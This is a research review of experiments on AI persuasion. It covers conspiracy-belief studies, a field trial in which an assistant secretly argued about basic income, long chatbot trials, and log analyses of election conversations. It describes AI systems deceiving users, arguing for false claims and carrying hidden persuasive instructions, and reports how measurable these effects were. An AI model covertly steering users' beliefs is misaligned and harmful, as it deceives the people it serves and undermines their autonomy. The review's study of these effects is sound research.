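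A researcher would conclude from beliefs alone that AI can mislead people about as well as it can correct them, and from posts alone that misleading people hardly spreads the false claim any further. A doctor cares what a patient believes about a vaccine, whether or not the patient posts about it, while someone who studies how rumors spread may care more about the posts.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suspect that people are more careful about doubtful claims in public, where a mistake can damage their reputation. The lack of a control group matters more here, because people may be less willing to share a second post on the same subject. This reluctance would hide part of the effect of arguments for the theory, but it could not explain why so many more people became willing to post against it.

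The size of the contrast also depends on which conversations are included. Across all conversations, arguments against a theory had 28 times as large an effect on posts as arguments in favor, mostly because of GPT-5.2's refusals. The ratio fell to about three when the researchers kept only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions. All the posts were hypothetical, because the researchers did not want anyone to publish false claims.

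The same change in answers to a questionnaire can look small or large depending on how researchers score it. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by about half a point on a five-point scale. When they treated one of the questions, on a basic income of $1,500 a month, as a vote for or against, the shift was 21 percentage points. Many people were close enough to the dividing line that a half-point change moved them to the other side.

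### Whether the rating exaggerates the change

The usual procedure in conspiracy experiments could inflate the effect in two ways. Participants explain their reasons for believing a theory before they first rate it, and writing the reasons down may change the rating. The statement they rate also tends to include those reasons. Someone who believes that NASA faked the moon landing because the flag seems to wave might learn why the flag moved, lower her rating of the whole statement, and still think that NASA faked the landing.

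In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested both possibilities and several other changes to the procedure by randomly assigning 1,290 people to eight versions of it.

| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Usual procedure | 10.9 |
| First rating before participants explain their reasons | 10.3 |
| Rated statement leaves out participants' reasons | 13.3 |
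| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants told that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Shorter AI replies | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Neither change to the measurement made a detectable difference. The comparison is most reassuring about the moon-landing problem, since leaving participants' reasons out of the statement probably shrinks the effect by no more than about 1.6 points. Changing when people give the first rating could still make the effect almost 5 points smaller than with the usual procedure. Timing might therefore account for some of the effect, but not most of it.

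The version with shorter replies halved the number of words and cut the number of claims by about a third, without making the AI detectably less persuasive. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, whose speed limit removed two thirds of the claims and four fifths of the words, because additional claims may add very little beyond some point.

In the second experiment, among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23.1% ended below it after discussing their theory, compared with 1.5% after a control conversation about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs.

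### Participants who guess the purpose

Having the control group chat about cats doesn't correct for demand effects, in which participants change their answers to be helpful to the researchers. A person who has just spent ten minutes hearing why her theory is wrong can guess that the researchers hope she will lower her rating of it, while a person who has talked about cats gets no such hint.

The version without facts is probably the best evidence against a large demand effect. In it, the AI still told participants that their theory was false and tried to talk them out of it, mostly with stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. Participants could guess the purpose just as easily, but belief fell by only 3.8 points. If politeness alone had caused the change, belief would have fallen by a similar amount in both versions. However, people may be more willing to please when the AI has given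 them a respectable reason to change their answer.

Researchers can also tell participants the experiment's purpose. If participants mainly wanted to please the researchers, telling them that the AI would try to change their minds should have made the effect larger. The effect was 1.8 points smaller, although the uncertainty range includes increases of up to about 2.5 points.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a much stronger effect of knowing the purpose. Some of the 3,208 participants in its two studies read a warning before talking with a model instructed to shift their views. A warning reduced persuasion by about 46% in the pooled estimate. This does not necessarily conflict with *Just the Facts*, because the experiment on conspiracy theories was too small to rule out a reduction of that size (5.0 of 10.9 points).

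Warnings create their own demand effect. Participants who have just read that AI can be manipulative may think they are supposed to resist it, and leave the slider where it was. The true protection could therefore be smaller than 46%.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues offer another argument that participants were not just trying to please the researchers. When the AI argued for a conspiracy theory, participants' beliefs changed but their willingness to post did not, although they had the same reason to please the researchers on both questions. The argument has some force, but it assumes that pleasing the researchers is equally easy on both. Someone might be willing to add ten points to a private rating but not to say that she would publicly accuse the government of spraying chemicals from airplanes.

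### Attention and dropout

Researchers pay participants to stay in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour and removed people who failed a test of whether they were engaging with the task. In *Just the Facts*, participants had to pass attention checks and write coherent answers. These rules improve the data, but the measured effects are for people who read what the assistant wrote, and many people at home would stop reading early in the conversation.

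An election study from the California Institute of Technology suggests that participants' attention matters. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, recruited 5,432 registered US voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Some first received AI-written material that refuted rumors about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls, either as an article or in a chatbot conversation. Others received material on unrelated aspects of voting. Both groups then read real articles that spread the rumors. The refutations reduced belief in the rumors, and the estimates were larger when the researchers kept only people who had engaged with the material. Excluding the others weakens the protection of random assignment, but larger estimates are what one would expect if inattentive participants learn little.

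Dropout after random assignment threatens the comparison more directly. Between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments left before the final rating. In the first two experiments, people with human partners left more often, perhaps because they had to wait a minute and a half for each reply. If the people who left were the easiest to persuade, the human persuaders would look less persuasive than they were.

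The researchers used Lee bounds to calculate how much dropout could have distorted this result. Suppose that 97 of 100 people finish in one group and 94 of 100 in the other. The researcher compares the average ratings twice, first without the three highest ratings from the larger group, then without its three lowest. The true difference should lie between the two results, as long as being in one group rather than the other doesn't make some people more likely to leave and others less likely. The AI's lead was above zero even at the lower bound.

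Exclusions before random assignment don't bias the comparison, but they narrow the group it applies to. Of the 3,988 people who began the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, 1,290 remained in the analysis. The largest excluded group, 1,828 people, had not described a conspiracy theory. Others were excluded for using a phone, which may be how many people ordinarily talk to an assistant.

### How long the effects last

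How much of the effect remains in follow-ups varies widely between studies. In an experiment on conspiracy beliefs that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024, the effect had not noticeably declined after two months. When Lin and colleagues tested AI conversations about election candidates, including Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, about a third of the initial shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

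| Experiment | Outcome | Delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Chen and colleagues | Support for a policy | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Lin and colleagues | Views of candidates | Weeks | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Support for policies | 5–10 months | About a seventh |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Donations | About 4.5 months | No detectable advantage over control |
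| Linegar and colleagues | Belief in election rumors | 1–3 weeks | A detectable effect |
| Linegar and colleagues | Confidence in elections | 1–3 weeks | No effect of similar size |

How much of a change in belief remains at follow-up may depend on the topic as well as the delay. A person who learns why a flag moved on the moon may not hear about it again for years, while someone who changes her mind about a tax soon hears new arguments about it. This is only a guess, because no experiment in the table randomly varied the topic and followed all participants for the same length of time.

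Before the election, the AI-written material in Linegar and colleagues' study increased voters' confidence that the count would be fair. When 4,385 of the participants answered again between 11 and 15 November, the researchers found no lasting effect of the same size on confidence, although the effect on belief in rumors remained. They think the election result is responsible, because people tend to trust the count more when their candidate wins and less when their candidate loses. Changes that large can hide the influence of one conversation, so the effect on confidence may have faded for reasons that have little to do with memory.

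Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months can't come from participants who merely told researchers what they wanted to hear. This is convincing for the part that lasted, but the follow-up can't show whether the 11 points that disappeared reflected real opinions that faded or answers that people never quite meant. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

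Ethics limits what researchers can learn about lasting harm. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues corrected every false claim as soon as participants had given their final rating. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. This is encouraging, but participants also had a reason to lower their ratings because they had just learned that the AI had deceived them. Nobody knows how long the false belief would have lasted without the correction, and an experiment to find out would be hard to justify.

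### Persuasion once a conversation takes place

The best-supported conclusion is that an assistant instructed to persuade can change the attitudes and beliefs of people who have agreed to talk with it. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction in conspiracy belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. That is about half the effect in *Just the Facts*, whose figure is larger partly because its participants' starting ratings fell within a narrow range.

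A single answer from an assistant could be persuasive without a full conversation if it responds closely to what the user believes. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, some participants received one AI-written message that answered their own account of the theory. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a conversation, and the researchers estimate that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect.

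The average effect also depends on who takes part. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues pooled their four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Applying these results to an assistant's regular users therefore requires knowing how they differ from the participants in both trust and frequency of use. The effects of these differences could partly cancel out.

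These experiments can't measure how often such conversations happen in ordinary use. The researchers choose the subject, give the assistant its aim and pay people to keep typing, so nearly every participant is exposed. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained argument would be hard to reproduce outside a paid study. Velez and colleagues note that few users raise any particular political topic. Their covert chatbot, which could make its case only when an opening arose, had about a tenth of the effect of one direct conversation.

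## Field experiments lasting weeks

In a field experiment, researchers assign people to different versions of a product and let them use it for their own purposes. Velez and colleagues tested their covert chatbot this way from June to October 2026. Participants could ask it about a rash, a cover letter or a trip to Lisbon, and it could argue for a position only when a suitable subject came up. The experiment therefore measures both how often people encounter persuasive content and how it affects those who do.

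### A purpose-built assistant

OpenAI could change ChatGPT's instructions for a random set of users, but outside researchers can't, so Velez and colleagues built their own assistant. It could search the web, read uploaded files, write code and hold spoken conversations. People who already used another assistant could have it summarize their preferences, then give the summary to the new one. The new assistant used the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. During the eight weeks of covert persuasion, 28% of users switched at least once.

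In one study, researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. For four weeks, they paid participants to do small tasks with an AI assistant, such as planning a trip or looking up economic data. Most persuasion experiments use a chatbot that participants have never used before, and people may be easier to influence once they know and trust an assistant. Participants' average trust in this assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

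On 4 August, the researchers sorted 3,160 people who were still active into blocks of 20 with similar views on basic income, trust in the assistant, and use of it. They then randomly assigned each person within a block to a group.

| Group | People | Assistant for the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of basic income | About autumn |
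| Overt | 632 | Unmodified | Openly persuasive, about basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |

The hidden instruction allowed the assistant one brief mention per conversation, and only where it suited the subject. A second model checked each mention, and if one at the end of a reply looked forced, the software deleted the paragraph containing it before the user saw it. All participants could earn $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

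Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have settled views on it and because it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. AI companies might want to promote the policy, since some people in the industry see it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

In the final survey, participants answered three questions on basic income, took part in the conversation listed in the table, and answered the same questions again. The first answers show the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, and the second the effect of the overt conversation. About 81% of each group took the survey, so dropout is unlikely to have distorted the comparison.

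### How often the arguments reached people

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter a mention of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to the assistant's daily digest and, a week later, put suggested economic topics on its home page. All three groups saw both features. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered a mention. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

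Counting every mention of basic income as exposure is generous, because the assistant sometimes raised the topic without clearly taking its assigned side. Only 44% of the covert group had at least one conversation in which it clearly took that side. Arguments for basic income were easier to fit in than arguments against it. Among people whose assistant was assigned to favor the policy, 65% encountered a mention, compared with 56% of those whose assistant was assigned to oppose it. When the assistant argued against basic income, it also tended to begin by acknowledging the policy's benefits.

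Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. The assistant would have had fewer chances to bring up other political subjects. On the platform, 1.8% of conversations featured economic problems and 4.5% featured everyday questions about money and work, but only 0.3% featured immigration and 0.04% abortion.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

| Outcome | Covert, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
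|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in SD (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift on a yes-or-no version of one question (95% interval) | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Felt that it was trying to persuade them | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
| Felt that it was biased | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |

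The evidence that the covert effect is small is stronger than the evidence that it exists. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant based on a one-sided test, which counts only movement in the expected direction as evidence. The test is legitimate because they registered it in advance, but the ordinary 95% interval just touches zero. The interval's upper end, 0.07 SD, is only about a fifth of the overt effect. Chance alone could explain the shift of 1 percentage point on the yes-or-no version of the question about $1,500 a month.

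Seven weekly surveys during the experiment also showed no detectable effect and no sign that one was building up. This is limited evidence, because each survey included only one question about basic income and most took place before half of the covert group had encountered a mention.

The tenfold difference is an average of two different results. Participants who opposed basic income heard arguments for it, and their views shifted by 0.057 SD with the covert assistant and 0.22 SD in the overt conversation, a ratio of about 4. Supporters heard arguments against it, and their views shifted by 0.022 and 0.42 SD, a ratio of about 19. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the covert estimates are so small that the ratios are very uncertain. But the pattern is consistent with the difficulty of making arguments against basic income covertly, since supporters' views did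 shift when the assistant could argue openly.

The two effects were also measured after different delays. Participants answered the questions within minutes of the overt conversation, but someone in the covert group might have last encountered basic income in August. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD overt effect lasted. If it faded to a seventh, as the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up did, about 0.05 SD would remain. Some of the covert effect would have faded by then too, so we can't tell how large the difference would have been a few months later.

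### The effect on people who encountered the arguments

The intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD includes many people who never encountered an argument about basic income. Velez and colleagues therefore also estimated the complier effect, counting someone as exposed only if the assistant had argued its assigned side in at least one conversation. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share with such a conversation by 51 percentage points. (This is more than the 44% given above, probably because that figure includes people who dropped out and used the assistant less.) The calculation is:

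complier effect = intent-to-treat effect ÷ rise in exposure = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

Dividing this way means attributing the whole shift to the people who encountered an argument because of the hidden instruction. The 95% interval is 0 to 0.14.

The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- **Comparable groups.** Without the hidden instruction, the groups would have had the same average attitudes. Random assignment makes this likely.
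- **The exclusion restriction.** The hidden instruction changed attitudes only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side.
- **Monotonicity.** The hidden instruction did not prevent anyone from having such a conversation.

The exclusion restriction is the most doubtful assumption. Some people encountered only a passing or hedged mention, and if this also influenced them, they account for part of the shift and the true complier effect is below 0.07 SD. Dividing the shift by the 60% who encountered any mention gives about 0.06 SD. Monotonicity is less of a concern, because fewer than 1% of people with the unmodified assistant had a conversation that would have counted as exposure.

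The calculation also treats someone who had one such conversation the same as someone who had six, so it gives the average effect of however much argument people received over eight weeks, not the effect of a single mention.

### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

If covert persuasion were as strong as overt persuasion but rarer, the complier effect (the effect on people who encountered an argument) would be about 0.36 SD. It is about a fifth of that. The tenfold difference between overt and covert persuasion is therefore the product of a factor of about 2, because half of the people never encountered an argument, and a factor of about 5, because the arguments had much less effect on those who did.

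Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who gave the assistant more openings were more persuaded. They took each person's conversations from the four weeks before the experiment and replayed the start of each one with the hidden instruction switched on. They used how often the assistant then argued about basic income to predict that person's later exposure. The experiment could not have influenced this prediction, whereas sorting people by how many persuasive conversations they actually had would have lost the protection of random assignment.

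The predictions worked fairly well. In the covert group, the third of people with the most predicted openings later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. But the effect on attitudes was no larger for people with more predicted openings. A one-standard-deviation increase in predicted exposure changed the effect by −0.003 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.045 to 0.038.

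This is good evidence that each covert conversation was less persuasive than the overt one. If they were equally persuasive, the effect should have been about 0.4 SD larger in the top third than in the bottom third, and the researchers could hardly have missed it. But ten covert mentions might well persuade people more than one does. The average person in the covert group had 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved by 0.034 SD, which suggests that each additional conversation would add only about 0.03 SD, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. People who often discuss economic questions may also have firmer views about them, which could hide an effect of additional exposure.

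In a typical covert conversation where basic income came up, the sentences that named it totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Length may not fully explain the smaller effect of the covert mentions. People with at least one covert persuasive conversation had about 2.7, so they received very roughly 150 words over the eight weeks. That is most of what the overt group received, yet the effect was a fifth as large. The word count probably understates the difference, because a conversation devoted to basic income is likely to contain many relevant sentences that don't name it. The form of the conversation may matter more than its length. In the overt conversation, participants could state their objections and get answers, while a covert mention might be two sentences at the end of advice about a job application.

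An earlier test on the same platform shows that a hidden instruction can have more influence when people discuss the relevant topic at length. During the familiarization month, the researchers randomly gave half the participants an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other half one instructed to present both sides. They then paid everyone to talk to their assistant about social media. The slanted instruction moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, about five times the covert effect in the main experiment. Three weeks later, 0.10 SD remained, and by nine weeks the estimate was 0.03 SD and indistinguishable from zero.

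The test involved a different subject and the researchers had not registered it in advance, so the comparison is rough. It is also the only part of the study with a factual question. Participants who had talked with the slanted assistant agreed less that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health, by 0.19 SD at first and about 0.1 SD eight weeks later. Most of them probably never learned that their assistant had presented only one side.

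### Participants with recent openings

The effects of covert arguments may also fade too quickly for a survey at the end to detect. Velez and colleagues looked at people who had given the assistant a chance to make such an argument, through something they wrote, shortly before they answered the survey.

| Latest opening | People | Intent-to-treat effect, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | 623 | 0.099 |
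| Within 7 days | 1,834 | 0.059 |
| Everyone, with or without an opening | 2,566 | 0.034 |

For people with an opening in the last 24 hours, the complier effect was 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the overt effect. This is consistent with a covert argument having some influence for a day or two and then wearing off.

The researchers warn against treating these estimates as causal, because people's own behavior during the experiment determined who was in each row. A participant who asks about rent the night before a survey may be worried about money, and so more open to arguments about basic income than someone who asked for a soup recipe. The effect could then be larger in the first row even if timing made no difference. The hidden instruction might also have changed who raised economic subjects, in which case the covert and comparison groups within a row would no longer be alike. It is reassuring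 that people in both groups had about 18 openings each over the eight weeks, but the totals could be similar even if different kinds of people raised those subjects in each group.

The estimate for the last 24 hours is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.17 SD that just includes the overall result. A better test would randomize each person's survey date and ask the questions soon after some openings and long after others.

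### What users noticed

Even a few short mentions changed how people saw the assistant. People in the covert group were more likely than those in the control group to feel that it was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, by 0.11 SD in each case. The hidden instruction had a larger effect on opinions of the assistant than on opinions of basic income.

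Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried covert persuasion could lose customers. Their evidence is suggestive. The four differences were only just statistically significant, and the researchers added these questions to their plan late in the experiment. Participants trusted the assistant no less and did not send detectably fewer messages. Annoyed users may have stayed because they were paid for ten conversations a week, in which case the experiment can't show whether they would have left an ordinary product. Participants had also learned from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more alert to it than a real company's customers would be.

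The researchers also checked how users might react if a company had its assistant argue more forcefully. They took 437 messages that the assistant had answered with a covert mention and generated a second reply to each, with instructions for overt persuasion. A reward model, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer, favored the covert reply in 67% of pairs. The result is plausible, since someone who asks for help with a budget may not want a speech about government policy, but users did not choose between the replies themselves.

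### Whether ordinary use would have a larger or smaller effect

Several features of the experiment probably made the covert effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers paid people to have conversations and changed the platform midway to encourage economic topics. They also picked an issue on which few people have firm opinions. A hidden campaign about abortion would have had far fewer opportunities, and the users it reached would have been harder to persuade. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform were about the 2026 midterm elections, although the experiment ended just over a month before the vote.

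Other features of the experiment probably made the effect smaller. The researchers only added a paragraph to the model's instructions, and they had eight weeks. A company that owned the model would have years, and could train it to be persuasive, have it draw on slanted sources or let it return to a subject several times in one conversation. The company might also push many positions at once, so that almost every political conversation gave the model a chance to persuade, although Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors would then find the slant more easily.

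The experiment also tested a particular kind of influence, in which the assistant always argues against what the user already thinks. Only about 7% of participants had no view of basic income at the start. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a company could build public support for a policy by persuading people who have no view of it, or by strengthening the views of mild supporters so that they turn out to vote for it.

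The participants also differed from typical voters. About 51% were registered Democrats, compared with 39% of all voters in the three states, and they had voted more regularly. It is hard to say whether the AI influenced them more or less than it would influence typical voters. People who vote regularly may have firmer opinions, but people who agree to use an unfamiliar AI system for three months may be unusually open to what it tells them.

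Because of these limits, the experiment is most informative about the simplest form of manipulation, in which someone secretly adds a restrained instruction about one issue to an otherwise ordinary assistant. This kind of manipulation has little effect over two months. The experiment is much less informative about manipulation by a company willing to retrain its model and risk discovery.

### Long trials with other outcomes

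Other researchers have run long trials mainly to study companionship and dependence. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 participants talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked.

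The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it, none of which is a belief about the world. The design would suit a study of beliefs, but it has two weaknesses. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, but they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to longer use. Fang and colleagues also acknowledge that, because everyone had a chatbot, holidays or the season could explain changes that occurred in all the groups.

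A shorter trial at Google DeepMind, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), comes slightly closer to measuring beliefs. In it, 992 people talked with an AI assistant about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Depending on the group, the assistant received no personal information about them, summaries of their earlier conversations, or a profile based on a questionnaire.

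The relevant outcomes are attitudes towards chatbots, such as whether it is acceptable to ask them for advice or friendship and how comfortable participants would feel doing so. After five days of conversation, participants in general found it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots. The conversations may have caused this change, but so may answering the same questions twice, and there was no group without a chatbot to separate the two effects.

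The comparisons between versions of the assistant are more reliable, but they can also mislead. After the first session, people whose assistant had a memory reported less willingness to follow its advice than people whose assistant had none, even though there was nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the added instructions on how to personalize replies caused the difference. A researcher who looked only at the names of the groups would have wrongly attributed it to memory.

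At the end of the trial, participants also did a task in which an AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Those who had used a personalized assistant accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. The task measures overreliance on suggestions about an object, so the result may not generalize to false claims about medicine or politics.

### A belief that changed over a month

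One long trial did find a change in a belief, though one about AI itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations, to make the AI warmer or colder by fixed amounts. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and sometimes claimed to have had experiences of their own.

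At the end, participants answered questions about whether AI is really conscious, has feelings and can suffer. People with the warmer versions scored 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than people with the colder ones, although most participants still believed that AI is not conscious. In a separate study, 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the questions a month later. The difference was 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

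Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated conversations before they generalize from one assistant to AI as a whole. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the single conversation might have changed beliefs for a day or a week, and the researchers would have missed it because they didn't ask until a month later. They also did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

Different exposure may explain why this result seems to conflict with the weak effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. The basic-income assistant could argue for basic income only when the subject was relevant, and in most conversations it wasn't. A warm assistant is warm in almost every reply, whatever the subject, so its users received the treatment every weekday. An assistant's manner may therefore influence beliefs more easily than its hidden opinions do, at least beliefs about what AI is like.

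| Trial | Length | What chance decided | Outcome closest to a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks, after four of familiarization | Hidden instruction or none | Attitude towards basic income |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Warmth, topic and memory | Belief that AI is conscious |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Text or voice, and type of topic | None |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | Source of personal information | Attitudes towards asking chatbots for advice |

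Every participant in these four trials used an assistant, so the trials can show how one version compares with another, but not whether using an ordinary assistant for weeks changes what people believe.

### Trials of ordinary assistants

To answer that question, researchers need to give some people an assistant with no persuasive aim, give others no assistant, and ask both groups about their beliefs. Most existing studies do only part of this. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned participants to research political topics either with a chatbot or by searching the internet. Before and after, each participant answered questions about the two topics they researched and two others that served as a comparison. The experiment used ordinary models and measured beliefs about real issues,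 but only within one research session.

*BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher) surveyed California voters three times in the weeks around the November 2024 election. Some could use a chatbot with access to the official voter guide, and others used a conventional digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions about the ballot measures. This result may not apply to people who ask a general-purpose assistant how to vote, because the chatbot was a specialized tool with a reliable source.

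Researchers at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 people for a month while they judged whether news items were real or fake. In each of three sessions, participants rated some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again, and then rated new items without help. This let the researchers measure the chatbot's effect during a conversation separately from what people could do on their own afterwards. Some participants got worse the more they used the chatbot. But all 67 used it, so it is hard to rule out that those who got worse were just tired of the task.

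*AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (Eke and colleagues, 2026) is a registered experiment with about 3,000 university students in Benin around the presidential election of 12 April 2026. One third of the students receive nothing, one third receive free access to a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, and one third receive both that chatbot and a fact-checking one. They can use the chatbots as much or as little as they like from early April to mid-May. None of the other trials has this design. The researchers measure the students' political knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and votes. The registration gives June 2027 as the end date, and the researchers have not yet posted results.

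Because some students will ignore the chatbot, the researchers will again have to choose between estimating an intent-to-treat effect and a complier effect. The exclusion restriction could be harder to defend here than in the basic-income experiment, because the researchers encourage students to use the chatbots by giving them quizzes with prizes, and a student who prepares for a quiz may learn about politics from a newspaper or a friend. A second comparison group with the same quizzes but no chatbot would separate the effect of the quizzes from that of the chatbot.

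## Analysis of conversation logs

A conversation log is the stored text of what users and an assistant said to each other. AI companies hold logs from millions of people who use an assistant for their own reasons, without a researcher choosing the subject or paying them to continue. This makes logs the best record of what assistants tell people in ordinary use. But logs contain no survey questions, so researchers have to infer beliefs from what users type.

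### From stored conversations to published totals

Nobody could read a million conversations, and most users would not want anyone to try. Anthropic's solution was to have its own model do the reading. *Clio* (2024) introduced a system of that name, short for "Claude insights and observations", and likened it to Google Trends, which shows how often people search for something without revealing who they are. The company now calls the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on how such systems can leak private information despite their safeguards, set out the steps:

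1. Researchers draw a random sample of conversations from a fixed period.
2. Claude reads each conversation and answers the researchers' questions about it, such as what task the user is working on. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details.
3. Software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It sorts free-text answers into clusters with similar meanings, and Claude writes a description of each cluster.
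4. Software drops any cluster with too few conversations or users.
5. A model scores each remaining description for privacy, from 1 (names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (general details only).
6. The company releases the descriptions and totals, but not the conversations.

The accuracy of the totals depends on Claude's answers in the second step, so researchers compare some of its labels with human judgments. When Anthropic did this for the original system, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. That check covered only the topics of conversations, but a study of influence needs labels for how the assistant behaved or how the user felt. It is much harder to judge whether a conversation misled someone than whether it was about vaccines.

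The wording of a question can also produce a false finding. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude for each user's attitude towards running. Claude might label someone who wanted book recommendations as disliking running, because reading is a stationary activity. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", and not to treat the size of a cluster as a measure of how common a problem is.

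Privacy rules also limit the results. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size, and Anthropic plans to raise its own minimums substantially. A covert campaign that reached 30 people in a sample might be filtered out at the fourth step. The precautions seem to have worked in Anthropic's 2026 data release, since specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from it and failed.

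### Questions about the 2026 midterms

Anthropic used this system to study 250,000 conversations that people in the United States had on its consumer app. The shares in the table come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), and the counts are those shares multiplied by 250,000. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reports that the sample was random and covered 21–27 September.

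| Subject of the conversation | Share | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

The sample is large enough to measure the first two shares precisely, but not the last two. If Anthropic found 25 requests for a voting recommendation, chance alone could have put the count anywhere from about 16 to 37. EconoTimes reports that 0.01% was the upper end of Anthropic's 95% interval, in which case the count was probably nearer 15. Either number is too small to show whether Claude treated the two parties differently, let alone whether its answers changed any votes.

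These are also shares of conversations, not of people. Suppose every user has ten conversations a week and no one has more than one about the election. If 0.51% of conversations are about the election, 5.1% of users have had one that week. If instead a few users have most of the election conversations, the share of users is much smaller. To estimate how many people an assistant could have influenced, researchers need to count distinct users as well as conversations.

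Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in a quiet week in September. The September week was therefore a poor guide to November. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures than on other contests. Many voters have no firm view of such contests, so assistants may have the most influence in these conversations, which are a small part of the total.

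Comparisons with the previous election are difficult. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) put election-related activity at just over 1% of use in the weeks before that year's US vote. But this figure also included use by companies that build Claude into their own software, and such use may rarely involve elections.

The measured share of political conversations can depend as much on the definition of politics as on the date. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (Free Systems, 2026) analyzed totals that Anthropic had released for April and May 2026 and found that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations, compared with 5.75% in Anthropic's September study. Much of the difference probably comes from labeling. A student's request for help with an essay on housing policy may count as political under the broad definition and as homework under the narrow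 one.

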